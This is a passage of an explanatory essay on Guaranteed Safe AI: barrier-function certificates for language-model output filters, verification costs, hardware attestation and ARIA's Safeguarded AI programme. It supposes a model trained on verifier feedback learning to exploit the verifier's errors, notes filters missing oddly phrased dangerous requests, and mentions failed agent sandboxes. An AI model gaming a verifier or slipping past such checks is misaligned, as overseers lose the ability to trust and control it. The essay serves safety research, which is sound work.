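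Finally, they reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least states them. A stated assumption is easier to challenge, but people may still fail to notice that it is false. In 2026, developers tested AI agents in environments they assumed were isolated from real systems, and in several cases the isolation failed.

### Certificates for a language model

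Value functions are most relevant to the third premise. A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. This process is an MDP in which the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the text with that token added. The dynamics are therefore known exactly, which isn't true of any physical robot.

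Suppose a separate classifier labels every text as harmful or acceptable, and the unsafe set contains the texts it labels harmful. The optimal value function then gives no information beyond the labels. The model can always stop writing, so every acceptable text is recoverable. A function that is 0 on acceptable texts and −1 on harmful ones is therefore already a barrier function, and no barrier function could certify more texts. The corresponding filter runs the classifier on each candidate text, rejects any token that would get the text labeled harmful, and stops if no token is left. The output never gets a harmful label, by the same induction as for any invariant.

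This proof holds for a language model of any size and requires no analysis of its network. But it covers only the classifier's labels, so if the classifier accepts dangerous instructions that are phrased unusually, the filter will let them through. The difficulty now lies entirely in the specification, which is itself a neural network. Dalrymple and colleagues assign level 4 to specifications that are written in formal logic but rely on networks for some of their concepts.

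The value function of the model's own policy is more informative. If the reward is 1 when the text first becomes harmful and there is no discounting, this function gives the probability that the text will become harmful if the model keeps writing without a filter. A developer could use it to intervene before the model completes a dangerous answer. To prove that a learned version never understates this probability, a checker would have to confirm the supermartingale condition for every text, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{4,699}$ texts of 1,000 tokens.

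The learned function could instead take the network's internal activations as its state. As with models learned from images, a proof would have to show that this state contains all the information relevant to the label. Without such a proof, the function is a statistical predictor, which may be useful but is not a certificate.

The exact dynamics also cover only the text. Once a language model can send emails or run programs, the state includes other computers and the people who read the emails, so the second premise is again the obstacle.

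A developer can certify what a language model produces instead of the model itself. In Dalrymple and colleagues' scheme, an AI system's internal workings don't matter as long as the verifier approves its output. If a language model writes a controller for a power grid, the verifier only has to examine the controller. Delgrange proposes a related loop in which a language model writes a world model as a program in a formal language, a verifier looks for inconsistencies, and the language model revises the program. He suggests using the verifier's feedback as a reward for training the language model, although the model could then learn to exploit the verifier's errors.

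### The cost of checking

Even simple properties of ordinary software are expensive to prove, because the work requires rare expertise. Dalrymple and colleagues accept this and propose training AI systems to write the proofs. Such a system would learn only mathematics and computer science, and could only submit statements and proofs to a theorem prover. People wouldn't need to trust the system or understand its proofs, because a program of a few hundred lines can check them.

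Dickson agrees that AI will probably help with proving theorems, but he doubts that it will help enough with modelling and specification, which he considers harder. Ammann's account is compatible with this. She writes that as AI systems take over proof search, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people have to audit carefully.

Better provers may also fall short when the system contains a large neural network, because there may be no short proof for them to find. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest splitting a proof into parts for separate components, or replacing a network with conventional software that does the same job and is easier to verify. Both options work better for a grid controller or a chip than for a general assistant, whose developers may not be able to say what the components should do.

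They also argue that the cost per system will fall, because developers can reuse specifications and verification methods. This is plausible for systems that do similar jobs. But retraining a policy may invalidate its certificate, so the developer has to run the check again.

### Connecting the proof to the machine

The fifth premise requires that the system in use is the one the proof describes. Dickson asks how a buyer could know that a DNA synthesiser matches its proof, with no hidden backdoor or manufacturing defect. Someone using a chatbot on a company's servers has no way to tell which program is answering. Dickson concludes that any guarantee for a physical system would need continuous, intensive inspections, which he doesn't expect AI companies to accept.

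Dalrymple and colleagues describe hardware that could reduce the need for inspections. It would come with proofs about its physical components, and sensors would erase its secret keys if anyone tampered with it, so it could no longer pass as the certified machine. Ammann treats the problem as open. She points to zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the data behind it, as one line of research that might help.

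A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* considers it "risible" to claim that useful cautious models are feasible. He supports monitoring systems while they run, but says monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. This last point misreads the proposal, because the guarantee is relative to the world model and the monitors are meant to detect when that model is wrong.

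Somebody must also make developers use the verifier. A company that releases uncertified systems avoids the cost of certification and may offer a more capable product. Hatfield-Dodds says that building formally verified tools instead of generally capable AI is uncompetitive. Dalrymple and colleagues say that their paper addresses the technical problem, and that solving it is not enough without global adoption of the solutions.

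### From gatekeepers to cybersecurity

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, has tested several of these premises in practice. Its *Safeguarded AI* programme has a budget of £59 million, according to the programme's page. Dalrymple led the programme before becoming an adviser, and Ammann, who also co-wrote the paper, now directs it. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. The programme's founders hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

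By May 2026 the programme had largely given up on that consensus. Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA adds that rapid progress in AI disproved the hypothesis that high-risk systems might not become openly available. Both statements concern the fifth premise, regardless of whether the mathematics works.

Faster progress also changed the programme's spending. The programme had set aside £18 million for training AI systems to build models and proofs. In an interview that ARIA (2025) published in November, the programme's leadership said it would probably have rejected every applicant, because it expected general AI systems to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. The programme instead spent the money on open-source tools for writing models, specifications and proofs. ARIA also dropped a planned second round of funding for applications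 to physical systems, although existing projects continue. In a new call, open until 1 July 2026, ARIA sought teams to build and verify security-critical software and hardware, and other teams to attack the results.

The published results are still far from a certified general-purpose system. One team interviewed more than 80 pharmaceutical supply chain workers, modelled the processes mathematically, and is now developing tools with industrial partners. Two ARIA projects and a grant from the research council EPSRC supported Abate and colleagues' theorems on value functions and their experiments in the 400-cell maze.

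Ammann's plan still includes certificates of this kind, such as barrier functions and supermartingales. Her example is a neural network that keeps a power grid stable. She argues that a direct proof for such a controller may be infeasible, but that one could train a certificate and check it with little computation. A grid is a more promising case than a chatbot because engineers can state its limits in numbers and bound many of the disturbances. A grid's equations may still have far more variables than the systems in published certificate experiments, so it remains to be shown that the check would need little computation.

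In cybersecurity, the second premise is easier to satisfy, because a programming language defines exactly what each instruction does. Ammann cites an American military research programme in which formally verified components, including the seL4 operating-system kernel, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers. One test system was a crewed helicopter, though the proofs covered only the software and not the flight. Dickson makes the same distinction about a Mars lander whose engineers verified its code. In one analysis, software accounted for only about a fifth of the failure risk of Mars missions.

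Even a model of a computer can be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues report that attackers have broken into some formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs had left out.
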